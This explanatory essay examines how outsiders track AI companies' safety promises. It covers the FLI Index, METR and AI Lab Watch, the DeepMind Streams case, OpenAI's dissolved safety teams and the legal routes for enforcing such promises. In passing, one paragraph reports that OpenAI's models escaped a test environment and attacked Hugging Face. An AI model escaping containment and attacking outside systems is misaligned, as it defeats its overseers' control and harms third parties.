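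The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. They said that OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

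These are changes to formal policies, and the reviewers had good reason to treat them as a pattern. But a letter grade doesn't distinguish a company that announced new terms before the old ones mattered from one that waited until it had broken them. The Future of Life Institute also notes that, between 2024 and 2026, all four companies abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models. Judging whether each company broke a promise would require the date and wording of its ban.

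The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and not every reviewer graded every area. Their individual grades are confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence the reviewers used, which takes up most of the document, but can't work out how it led to a grade. A dispute over the Index is therefore harder to settle than one over Palantir's three points.

The survey is the most useful part for learning about unpublished practices. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that outside testing was finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Outsiders would have struggled to learn either fact from published documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also responded. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the first edition.

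Mistral objected to the result, telling Axios that the Index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also said it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The point about open-weight models has some merit where the Index tests how a model behaves as released. But it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta published one while it was still releasing open-weight models.

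Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that the higher response rate "shows that they care". As chair, he has an interest in believing this. A 2024 study of an older index, which rates technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights, provides some independent evidence that scorecards have an effect. The researcher read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, the study found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information to use. This is evidence that scorecards help campaigners, but it doesn't establish that they change what companies do.

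### Checking whether a document exists, and whether it has changed

Some promises can be tracked with little judgement. The Seoul commitments required each signatory to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR keeps a list of these frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with the dates when companies published and updated them. In December 2025 the list contained frameworks from twelve companies, followed by the Seoul signatories that had not published one.

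Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were among the twelve, so by METR's list they had kept the promise to publish, though xAI was late with a usable framework. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR may have overlooked a document or decided that it didn't qualify, so a tracker should ask these six before calling the promise broken.

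The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework. This was more than a year after the deadline, so the status for both is "broken". The Index nevertheless gave companies without a framework some credit for having signed relevant safety commitments. If those included the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Z.ai gained marks for making a promise they had not kept.

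The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker goes further than METR's list by grading signatories on how well they have met the commitments, so a company can't pass just by publishing a document with the right title. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, rates the frameworks themselves in depth, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators. These assessments require more judgement than a list does, but they can distinguish a careful framework from a page of placeholders.

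The Midas Project also monitors companies' policy pages for edits, which is the best available defence against unannounced changes. The group noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, but comparing two copies of the page could show only that the text was gone, not whether the company had abandoned the promise. The Midas Project has also alleged that some companies' conduct broke California law, which makes it more adversarial than METR.

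### The nearest thing to a record of informal promises

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch comes closest to tracking informal commitments. One page lists what companies have committed to, and another collects what he calls integrity incidents, such as broken promises and misleading statements. Both pages are separate from the site's scorecard, so their entries don't affect a company's score. When he announced the commitments page, Stein-Perlman invited readers to send in anything missing, which is a sensible way to find promises scattered across blog posts and interviews.

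He also wrote that he intended to keep the commitments page up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025. He was one person stating an intention about a free service, so it would be harsh to call this a broken promise, but the gap affects other trackers. The institute uses the site's list of companies' safety research, and for the 2026 Index it had to add the work published since the last update. Nobody seems to have done the same for the informal commitments. By the time the pages were a year old, Musk's promise to open Grok 3 had come due and xAI had promised to delete its users' code.

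ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares what AI leaders have said with what they later did. It describes itself as a collection of inconsistent statements, shifting baselines and broken promises, and it doesn't give a fulfilment rate. The format is easy to read and useful for finding quotations, but it mixes promises with other kinds of statement. One entry contrasts Altman's remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder worries, which is a change of opinion about risk rather than a broken promise. Two of the entries on Amodei concern policy positions rather than promises. They contrast his support for government testing, or for treating extinction risk as a priority, with Anthropic's lobbying on a California bill.

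One entry on Amodei does concern a promise. It records that Anthropic "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" and then quotes the company's boast about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The entry omits that people disagree about what the original assurance was. The page also gives Anthropic's reported valuation as $18.4 billion, which was out of date long before the company's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion in 2026.

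### Does anyone track private promises?

The next table shows which promises each tracker checks, sorted by the channel the company used to make them. "Some" means the tracker includes such promises when it comes across them but does not search for them systematically.

| Tracker | Pledges and safety frameworks | Blog posts and web pages | Interviews, social media and testimony | Emails and private talks | Partnership terms |
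|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Brennan Center | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Some | As background | No | Some, through its survey |
| *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Midas Project's monitoring of edits | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
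| AI Lab Watch | Yes | Yes | Some | Some, once public | Some, once public |
| ControlAI | Some | Yes | Yes | Some, once public | No |

Trackers do cover a few private promises. ControlAI lists Amodei's assurance to Anthropic's early backers, and AI Lab Watch's page on integrity has a section on Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, private terms that stopped people from criticising the company. In both cases, the tracker recorded a promise or agreement that someone else had already made public.

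The Future of Life Institute does a little better because it surveys companies about arrangements that outsiders can't see. In its 2026 survey, it asked about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company, and whether the evaluator depends on the company commercially. The answers would help readers judge the evaluator's independence, but they don't show whether the company gave the evaluator the access it had promised. Checking that would require both sides to disclose the original terms.

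Agreements between companies are also hard to verify. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell each other about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information. The Future of Life Institute points out that the forum did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each company has kept the agreement, so its status is "cannot be verified". Wang and colleagues had given companies points for sharing information largely because they belonged to the forum.

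Outsiders track leaked private promises inconsistently, and they track almost none of those that haven't leaked. The recipient is usually the only outsider well placed to track a private promise. Recipients have little reason to publish what they find while the relationship is going well, and public trackers can't make them.

### Why a company can top one list and look worst on another

A list of broken promises favours companies that promise little. Suppose Company A makes 40 promises and keeps 36, Company B makes 5 and keeps 3, and Company C makes none. The list will show four broken promises for A, two for B and none for C. Anyone who ranks the companies by this count will put C first because it gave outsiders nothing to check, and A last even though A kept 90% of its promises and B kept only 60%.

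The bias remains even if the companies are equally reliable. If each has a 90% chance of keeping any one promise, independently of the others, a company with 5 promises has a 59% chance of keeping them all, while a company with 40 has about a 1.5% chance. A tracker can partly correct for this by reporting how many promises each company made alongside how many it broke. But it still can't give C a fulfilment rate, and each promise changes B's rate by 20 percentage points.

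In the discussion below AI Lab Watch's *New page*, a reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the section on Google DeepMind was. Stein-Perlman, the page's author, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic talk more in public and make more commitments, and that "this is good but entails that they have more integrity incidents". He said he knew of none at xAI, apart from Musk's personal affairs, because the company never talked about safety, but warned that "you shouldn't infer that xAI is virtuous or trustworthy". xAI has since made several promises that outsiders could check, and its record on them is mixed.

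He added that he lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and hears more about Anthropic than about other companies. He had originally wanted to compare the companies' overall integrity but gave up because he had little confidence in judgements he couldn't justify to others. AI Lab Watch still gave DeepMind a small amount of credit for mostly not getting caught breaking promises, which seems about right. A short list of broken promises is weak evidence of good conduct, especially when people haven't been looking for them.

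Scores based on disclosure have the opposite bias, because a company that publishes more has more chances to earn points. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores on the White House commitments, and Stein-Perlman expected the same two companies to have the most incidents. Both results could arise because these companies say more in public. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of how far to trust them.

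Trackers also differ in how they treat undisclosed information. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever a company had published too little about securing its model weights, while acknowledging that full openness about security could weaken it. The Future of Life Institute left spending on this protection out of its Index because companies rarely disclose it. Giving a zero penalises companies that have a good reason not to publish, while leaving the measure out lets careless companies escape a bad mark. Publishing a separate count of the cases where evidence is missing would be more informative, because readers could see how much those cases lower a company's score.

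Another weakness of relying on companies' documents is that they can be untrue. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. The White House commitment scores rest on the same assumption. Neither tracker can detect when a company describes a practice well but doesn't follow it, which is the kind of broken promise outsiders most need to know about.

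The trackers' own views can also affect their grades. Tegmark said in a statement released with the Index that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", and Axios noted that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. They may be right about the danger, but people who think nobody should be building such systems are likely to grade the companies building them harshly. Those views matter more for the low marks on plans to control superintelligence than for the finding that four companies loosened their pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing versions.

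Funding and access could influence the groups that track these promises. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, though the institute still gave his company xAI an F. METR depends on the companies on its list for access to their models, which may be one reason to keep the list factual. ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on AI development, so examples of bad faith help its case. Wang and colleagues worked at universities, and they disclose that one of them was separately involved in Europe's code of practice for AI and that another later went to work in government.

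None of these interests makes a finding false, and few people without a strong interest in the subject would spend months reading AI companies' policies. Readers are best protected when they can redo the work themselves. The researchers who scored the White House commitments released all 480 scores, with a reason for each and any source they had used, so a company that thinks it deserved a point can find the score and produce the missing document.

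## Why do organisations lose track of what they promised?

Trackers can often show that a company did not keep a promise but can seldom explain why. One possible reason is that nobody involved in the decision knew about the promise. Management researchers study this kind of loss in their work on organisational memory, which is the knowledge from an organisation's past that its members can still find and use.

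In 1991 the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed five places inside an organisation that hold such knowledge, plus the archives that outsiders keep. The table applies their list to a promise.

| Where the knowledge is | What it could hold about a promise | How the organisation loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The memory of whoever made the promise | That person leaves or forgets |
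| Culture | A shared belief that "we don't do that here" | New staff arrive who never learned it |
| Procedures | A step in the checklist for releasing a model | Someone rewrites the checklist |
| Structure | A role or team whose job includes keeping the promise | A reorganisation abolishes the role |
| The workplace | Regular contact between those who made the promise and those who must keep it | The two groups move apart |
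| Outside archives | Copies in the hands of recipients, newspapers or courts | The recipient's staff leave, or a website closes |

Organisational memory depends on somebody writing the promise down, keeping the record up to date and checking it before making a decision. Research on organisational forgetting also covers knowledge that an organisation never stored. This is the greater danger for informal commitments because, unlike a safety framework, which starts as a written procedure, they may only ever exist in one person's memory.

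### How a promise gets lost

A company can break a promise without anyone there deciding to. Suppose an executive emails an evaluator and promises four weeks of access to the company's next model. The executive does not record the promise anywhere the release team looks, so the team picks a launch date without knowing about it. Nobody has the job of arranging the access, because the executive expects the evaluator to ask for it and the evaluator expects the company to call. Then the executive leaves, or the company merges two departments, and the promise is not on the successor's list of current projects.

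If the executive has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the chance that they will still be there after four years is 41%. If a colleague with the same chance of leaving also knows about the promise, the chance that at least one of them will still be there rises to 65%. This assumes that their departures are independent, which they often aren't, because a reorganisation can break up a whole team at once.

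In this invented case, the evaluator still has the email, so its staff can recover the promise if they remember to look for it. A promise made in a meeting may leave no record.

### DeepMind's promise about patient data

Google's subsidiary DeepMind made a promise about hospital records that it seems, at first glance, to have forgotten. In 2015 it began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs public hospitals, to build Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients who may have acute kidney injury. DeepMind received the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test the app.

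Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, compared what DeepMind told the public with the signed agreement. DeepMind regularly assured people that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". But the eight-page agreement, which Google's British company signed with the trust in September 2015, did not cover how to keep the records separate from Google's other data. Powles and Hodson found that the assurances had little or no legal foundation in the dealings with the trust, but saw no reason to think they were insincere.

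DeepMind accepted part of this criticism. After Britain's data protection regulator questioned the legal basis for testing the app on patients' records, Suleyman and King conceded in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017) that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed about the rules DeepMind had agreed to follow. By then a fuller contract had replaced it. But the promise about Google still circulated in several versions. In July 2017 a spokeswoman said that the data would never be "linked to Google products or services or commercialised in any way", according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. In June 2018 DeepMind's website promised that data would never be "connected to Google accounts or services", leaving out "products", the word that would soon matter most.

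A panel of prominent outsiders that DeepMind had appointed to review its health work noticed that the promise was fragile. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire experts at DeepMind's expense. In its annual report of June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind's health unit to do something the unit had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The panel recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public commitments reliable despite changes of leadership and decisions by its owners, even where the law did not require it to keep them.

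The panel was also unsure what "connected" meant. DeepMind's breast-screening project was going to use a Google cloud service, and the panel warned that some people might think this broke the promise. It urged DeepMind to explain the promise in simple language, though it did not object to the cloud service, which many large companies use because it is secure.

Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. It said patient data would remain under the hospitals' "strict control" but did not mention the earlier promise. In The Verge's *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018), Powles called the move "an atrocious breach of trust" because Streams was now a Google product. DeepMind replied that its contracts, audits and data protection law still restricted how anyone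 could use the data. Sam Smith of the campaign group medConfidential said DeepMind had been adamant that it would not give the data to Google, but that this did not cover Alphabet giving Google the whole health unit.

Dominic King, who led the Streams team, then made a narrower promise. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won't share patient data with Google 'at this stage'*, he said the contracts had not moved to Google and would not move without the hospitals' consent. The public evidence suggests DeepMind kept this promise. In September, DeepMind (2019) announced that the transfer was complete and said it had given its partners time to ask questions and choose whether to continue. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reported that five NHS trusts signed with Google and a sixth, Yeovil, declined because it did not need Streams. Yeovil's refusal is good evidence that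 the hospitals had a real choice.

Whether DeepMind kept its original promise depends on what the promise meant. If it meant only that nobody would combine hospital records with people's Google accounts or use the records in Google's other products, there is no public sign that this happened, but outsiders can't inspect Google's systems, so the status is "cannot be verified". If it meant that the records would stay out of Google products altogether, the transfer broke it by September 2019. The second reading better fits the words "associated with Google accounts, products or services". The hospitals could release DeepMind from its promise to them, but DeepMind had also made the promise to the public, and its 2019 announcement mentioned only its partners' consent.

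DeepMind had not forgotten the promise. The panel had questioned the promise in print that June, and Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who had publicly defended it, was one of the three people who announced the transfer. But DeepMind gave up the structure that supported the promise, which consisted of a health unit separate from Google and a panel to oversee it.

Closing the panel undid other assurances too. Suleyman (2016) had told the public in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* that both the reviewers and the Royal Free could examine every access to patient data. In June 2018 DeepMind's health unit had agreed that the panel would judge it against twelve principles, which the panel intended to do every year. By November the panel was to be wound up, as Research Professional News reported. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that a panel designed for a British unit was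 unlikely to suit a global one. That may be a fair reason to replace the panel, but it does not explain who would do the reviews DeepMind had promised.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with safety or its mission, and news outlets reported that it had closed a fourth. A company can close a team and still keep its promises, although people often cite these closures as broken promises. For each team, an outsider has to check whether a promise to outsiders depended on it and who took over the work.

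Superalignment is the clearest case of a team tied to a promise, since OpenAI announced the team and the 20% compute promise together. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into wider research. That August John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left for Anthropic. OpenAI had therefore lost the team most closely tied to the promise and then an obvious person to take responsibility for it, which also made it harder for outsiders to know whom to ask about it.

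The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. When its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, he said that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz reported that the economic researchers would go to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The rest of the team's work had no named successor. One policy researcher who resigned afterwards told colleagues that they saw no place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work. OpenAI lost expertise, but no known promise to outsiders depended on the team.

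OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and disbanded it early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had given the team's members other roles. The mission never depended on those seven people, because it is the stated purpose of the whole company. But the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August, so anyone who had treated him as the contact for the team's old work would have needed to find a new one.

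The fourth team, Preparedness, assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and said that the leaders of its work on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its own report and said that, as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left his post as the team's head. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

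The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted in a correction that nobody disputes that senior staff in separate areas are now responsible for the team's work. OpenAI has made promises to outsiders about that work, including the Seoul commitments, which require the company to assess its models for severe risks, whichever team does it. In early August, after the team's reported closure, OpenAI slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so someone there was evidently still making such assessments.

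The Next Web reasonably argues that spreading the work out lets specialists sit beside the engineers who build the models, but it may also mean that no single team sees the whole picture. Frequent changes in leadership make this worse. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. By August, twelve executives had left OpenAI that year, according to a Business Insider count that The Next Web cites. A promise that one of them made in a meeting would now depend on whether they had told a colleague.

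### Losses on the recipient's side

Recipients lose track of promises too. Rishi Sunak, who had obtained promises of access to AI models in 2023, left office in July 2024. His civil servants stayed, but the new government had less reason to pursue promises its predecessor had announced, particularly if the exact terms had never been public.

Governments also rename and redirect the bodies that receive access. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on standards and national security. These changes did not cancel earlier promises, but a body that stops studying a risk may also stop asking for the access it needs to test for it. The company can then drop its promise without anyone complaining.

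Public records become harder to find as well. When a new American president takes office, the old White House website moves to an archive, so a link from 2023 may stop working even though the page still exists there. Web archives hold only the copies they happened to make. Many organisations also delete chat messages automatically after a set period, which can destroy both sides' only record of a promise at once.

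Silent edits are hard to detect because readers of the new page have no reason to suspect that it was changed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year after its October 2025 restructuring, accuses the company of quietly removing safety from the wording of its mission. A mission statement describes a purpose, so changing it does not by itself break a promise, but someone who had relied on the old wording would need an old copy to show what had changed. DeepMind handled its 2018 post about Streams better, adding a dated note when the transfer was complete.

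Critics' records can also be wrong. The report card counts Preparedness among the teams OpenAI dissolved, without mentioning OpenAI's denial. It also says the closure came "right before" an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web puts the reported closure weeks after the attack. A reader who relied on the report card would think OpenAI closed the team before the danger became obvious, rather than after.

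Trackers such as AI Lab Watch can also stop, and then nobody may check the recorded promises that fall due afterwards.

### Forgetting, abandonment or disagreement?

A company that has not done what it promised may have forgotten the promise, may have deliberately abandoned it, or may believe that it kept it. The table lists evidence that helps to tell these apart.

| Evidence | Forgetting | Deliberate abandonment | Honest disagreement about meaning |
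|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision-makers knew | None of them had the promise in mind | They knew they were breaking it | They knew of it and thought they were keeping it |
| When the company first explained its reading | Only after a reminder, if at all | Usually after the decision | Before the decision |
| What it does when reminded | It acts, or admits the lapse | It refuses, stalls or changes the subject | It defends the same reading as before |
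| Which promises lapse | Cheap ones as well as costly ones | Mostly costly ones | Those with ambiguous wording |

None of these signs is decisive. A company that abandoned a promise can pretend to have forgotten it, and one that honestly disagreed about what a promise meant may not have thought to record its interpretation. How demanding a promise is to keep is also an imperfect guide, because people forget less demanding promises more often.

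The public evidence shows that DeepMind had not forgotten its promise, but not whether the company abandoned it or honestly disagreed about what it meant. The panel's confusion over the cloud service shows that the wording was unclear before anyone announced the transfer. Even two critics of the transfer, Powles and Smith, read it differently. But DeepMind had been told in June 2018 to clarify the promise, and its leaders then announced the transfer without mentioning the promise. A memo from before November 2018 explaining why the transfer was compatible with the promise would support honest disagreement, while minutes in which executives accepted that they were breaking it would support abandonment.

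Musk's promise to open Grok 3 shows how an individual can remember a promise while the organisation loses track of it. His "Yes" in February 2026 shows that he remembered it, but there is no public evidence of whether he had assigned the task to anyone at xAI. Internal task lists and messages could show whether staff never received an instruction or received one that was later withdrawn.

Forgetting is more plausible for the list of dangerous capabilities that Altman promised to send to Senator Kennedy in 2023. The promise was easy to keep, but he made it aloud in the middle of a long hearing and did not say who would send the list. OpenAI may well have sent it, but if it did not, only its records could show why.

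Outsiders can rule out forgetting more easily than they can prove it. A single dated reminder, such as the panel's report, can show that a company knew about its promise. To prove forgetting, someone would have to establish what everyone involved in the decision had seen, which normally requires internal records. Outsiders also struggle to prove deliberate abandonment, because it depends on what people intended.

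A recipient can improve the public evidence by sending the company the exact words of the promise, asking who is now responsible for it, and publishing the date of the request. This gives a company that had forgotten the promise a chance to act, and a company that still does nothing months later can no longer blame a departed employee or a lost email.

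## When can an informal promise be enforced by law?

If reminding a company of its promise doesn't work, the recipient may be able to turn to a court or a regulator. Most of the leading developers are American, so US law matters most. Under US law, someone has to show that the promise falls under one of several narrow rules, because there is no general rule that a company must do what it said it would.

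| Route | What someone must prove | Who can bring a case | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both sides agreed on definite terms, and each gave or promised something in exchange | The parties, and sometimes a third party they meant to benefit | The recipient gave nothing in return |
| Promissory estoppel | The company made a clear promise, and the recipient reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so | Whoever relied on the promise | The promise was vague, or the recipient lost nothing |
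| Charitable trust | A donor gave property for a specific charitable purpose, and the charity used it for something else | The state attorney general, a trustee and often the donor | The gift had no specific conditions |
| Consumer deception (Section 5 of the FTC Act) | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state officials have similar laws | The promise had little to do with what consumers buy |
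| Securities fraud | A company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and they lost money | Investors who bought or sold, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and federal prosecutors | The statement was a forecast or general praise |
| False statements to Congress | A witness deliberately told Congress something false that mattered to its inquiry | Federal prosecutors | The answer was literally true, or nobody can prove what the witness knew |

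### Promises to a particular recipient

An exchange of emails can form a contract even if nobody signs anything. The usual obstacle is the requirement that each side give something in exchange. People who read Altman's post about GPT-4o gave OpenAI nothing for it. Subscribers did pay, but under written terms of service, and a court would want to know why a social media post should change those terms. An evaluator that tests a model in return for early access has a stronger case, and Microsoft's was stronger still because it had a signed contract with OpenAI.

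Promissory estoppel can help a recipient who has no contract. In 1982, campaign adviser Dan Cohen gave two Minnesota newspapers damaging court records about an opposing candidate after reporters promised not to name him. The papers named him anyway, and he lost his job. Minnesota's Supreme Court decided that the two sides had not meant to make a contract, but in 1992 it upheld an award of $200,000 under promissory estoppel.

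An evaluator could use the same argument. Suppose a developer promises an evaluator four weeks of access to a new model, starting on 1 March. The evaluator spends $80,000 on computers for the tests and turns down other work worth $50,000, and then the developer breaks its promise. A court could award the $80,000, less whatever the evaluator can recover by reselling the computers, and perhaps something for the lost work. The court would be much less likely to order the developer to provide access to the model.

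A researcher who turned down another job to join OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the promised 20% of compute could show both reliance and a loss. But the claim could still fail, because courts want a clear promise and the team never had a clear way to calculate the 20%.

### Statements to customers, investors and Congress

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so Section 5 is well suited to promises made carelessly. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it seeks an order and can fine the company for breaking it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled by accepting an order. Eight years later, in 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The case worked because the promises were about a product that consumers used. A promise to let the British government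 test a model would be much harder to enforce under Section 5.

States have their own versions of this law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Although the suit concerns how OpenAI described its product, it could matter for informal commitments because companies make many of their safety promises in the same interviews and posts that promote their products.

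Securities law also covers informal statements, including social media posts. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each without admitting or denying the allegations. Shareholders sued over the same tweet and lost before a jury in 2023. In a separate case, Twitter investors won a jury verdict that Musk had misled the market before he bought the company. He is appealing, according to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026).

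Lying to Congress is punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutions are rare. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. When Altman told Senator Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, he left out his indirect stake. A prosecutor would have to prove that the answer was false and that Altman knew it, and Altman could reply that he held no shares himself. His promise to send Kennedy a list would have been a false statement only if he never intended to send it.

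### Why vague promises and forecasts escape

A claim such as "we lead the industry on safety" is too vague for a court to measure. Lawyers call this puffery, and courts generally assume that reasonable people don't rely on it. OpenAI's "plenty of notice" is more definite, but a judge would still have to decide how many days that means.

Promises about the future are also harder to challenge as fraud, because a statement is a lie only if it is false when made. A promise to release a model next year does not become a lie just because the company later changes its mind. Anyone alleging fraud has to show that the company never meant to keep its word. Since 1995 a federal statute has also protected many forecasts by public companies from investors' lawsuits. It applies if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false.

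Companies therefore have a good legal reason to write "we intend to" instead of "we will". But the phrase does not protect them completely, because what someone intends is a fact, and an executive who announces an intention that the company has already dropped is making a false statement. The proof is usually in private notes or messages that outsiders never see, though they did see some in *Musk v. Altman*.

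### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the main test so far of whether promises among an AI company's founders can bind it. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling published on FindLaw, sets out the evidence. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and would not be organised for private gain. Musk gave about $38 million, of which $12.7 million paid for office space until September 2020.

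By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors could give, and were discussing a for-profit company. On 20 September Musk told the other founders to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board, that he would "like to continue" with that structure. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

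Musk had asked for a firm commitment, but the others replied with enthusiasm, a preference and a promise to try. None of them said how long OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. It helps Musk's case that he had made his money conditional on the answer, that the others knew this, and that they replied in terms that would keep him giving.

Brockman's private notes from November 2017 make the replies look worse. After one meeting he wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," and added, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." A b-corp is a type of for-profit company. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Notes like these are rare evidence of what someone intended, but they don't all help Musk, because someone who is trying not to say he is committed may believe he has made no commitment.

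Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. He sued in federal court on 5 August 2024. His complaint that November made 26 claims, but only two kinds remained by the start of the trial, according to DT Next's *Elon Musk withdraws fraud claims in OpenAI case before trial*. The table shows what happened to the main claims.

| Claim | Against | What happened |
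|---|---|---|
| Breach of an implied contract | OpenAI's side | Musk gave it up in October 2025, when the court made him choose between this and unjust enrichment |
| Interference with a contract | Microsoft | The judge rejected it in January 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | The judge rejected it in January 2026 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI's side | The judge dismissed them on 24 April 2026, at Musk's suggestion |
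| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI's side | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI's side | Too late |
| Helping to breach a duty to the charity | Microsoft | Too late |

Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk's unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft failed because his dealings with the company did not come close enough to a contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. His fraud claims survived the January ruling, and Brockman's notes would have been most useful for those claims. Musk's lawyers later dropped them, saying in a filing that this would streamline the case, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). They may also have wanted to avoid having to prove what Altman and Brockman were thinking in 2017.

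That left the charitable trust claim at the centre of the case. Under California law, a charitable trust requires a donor who intended to create it, some property and a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had not specified a purpose for his gifts, that donors have no right to enforce a trust anyway, and that giving much of the money through intermediaries had cut any remaining tie he had to it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. On the donor's right to sue, she relied partly on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue a Los Angeles medical school for not meeting the written conditions of an endowed chair. Musk had emails rather than written conditions of that kind. A federal trial judge's reading of state law doesn't bind other courts, but later donors can cite it.

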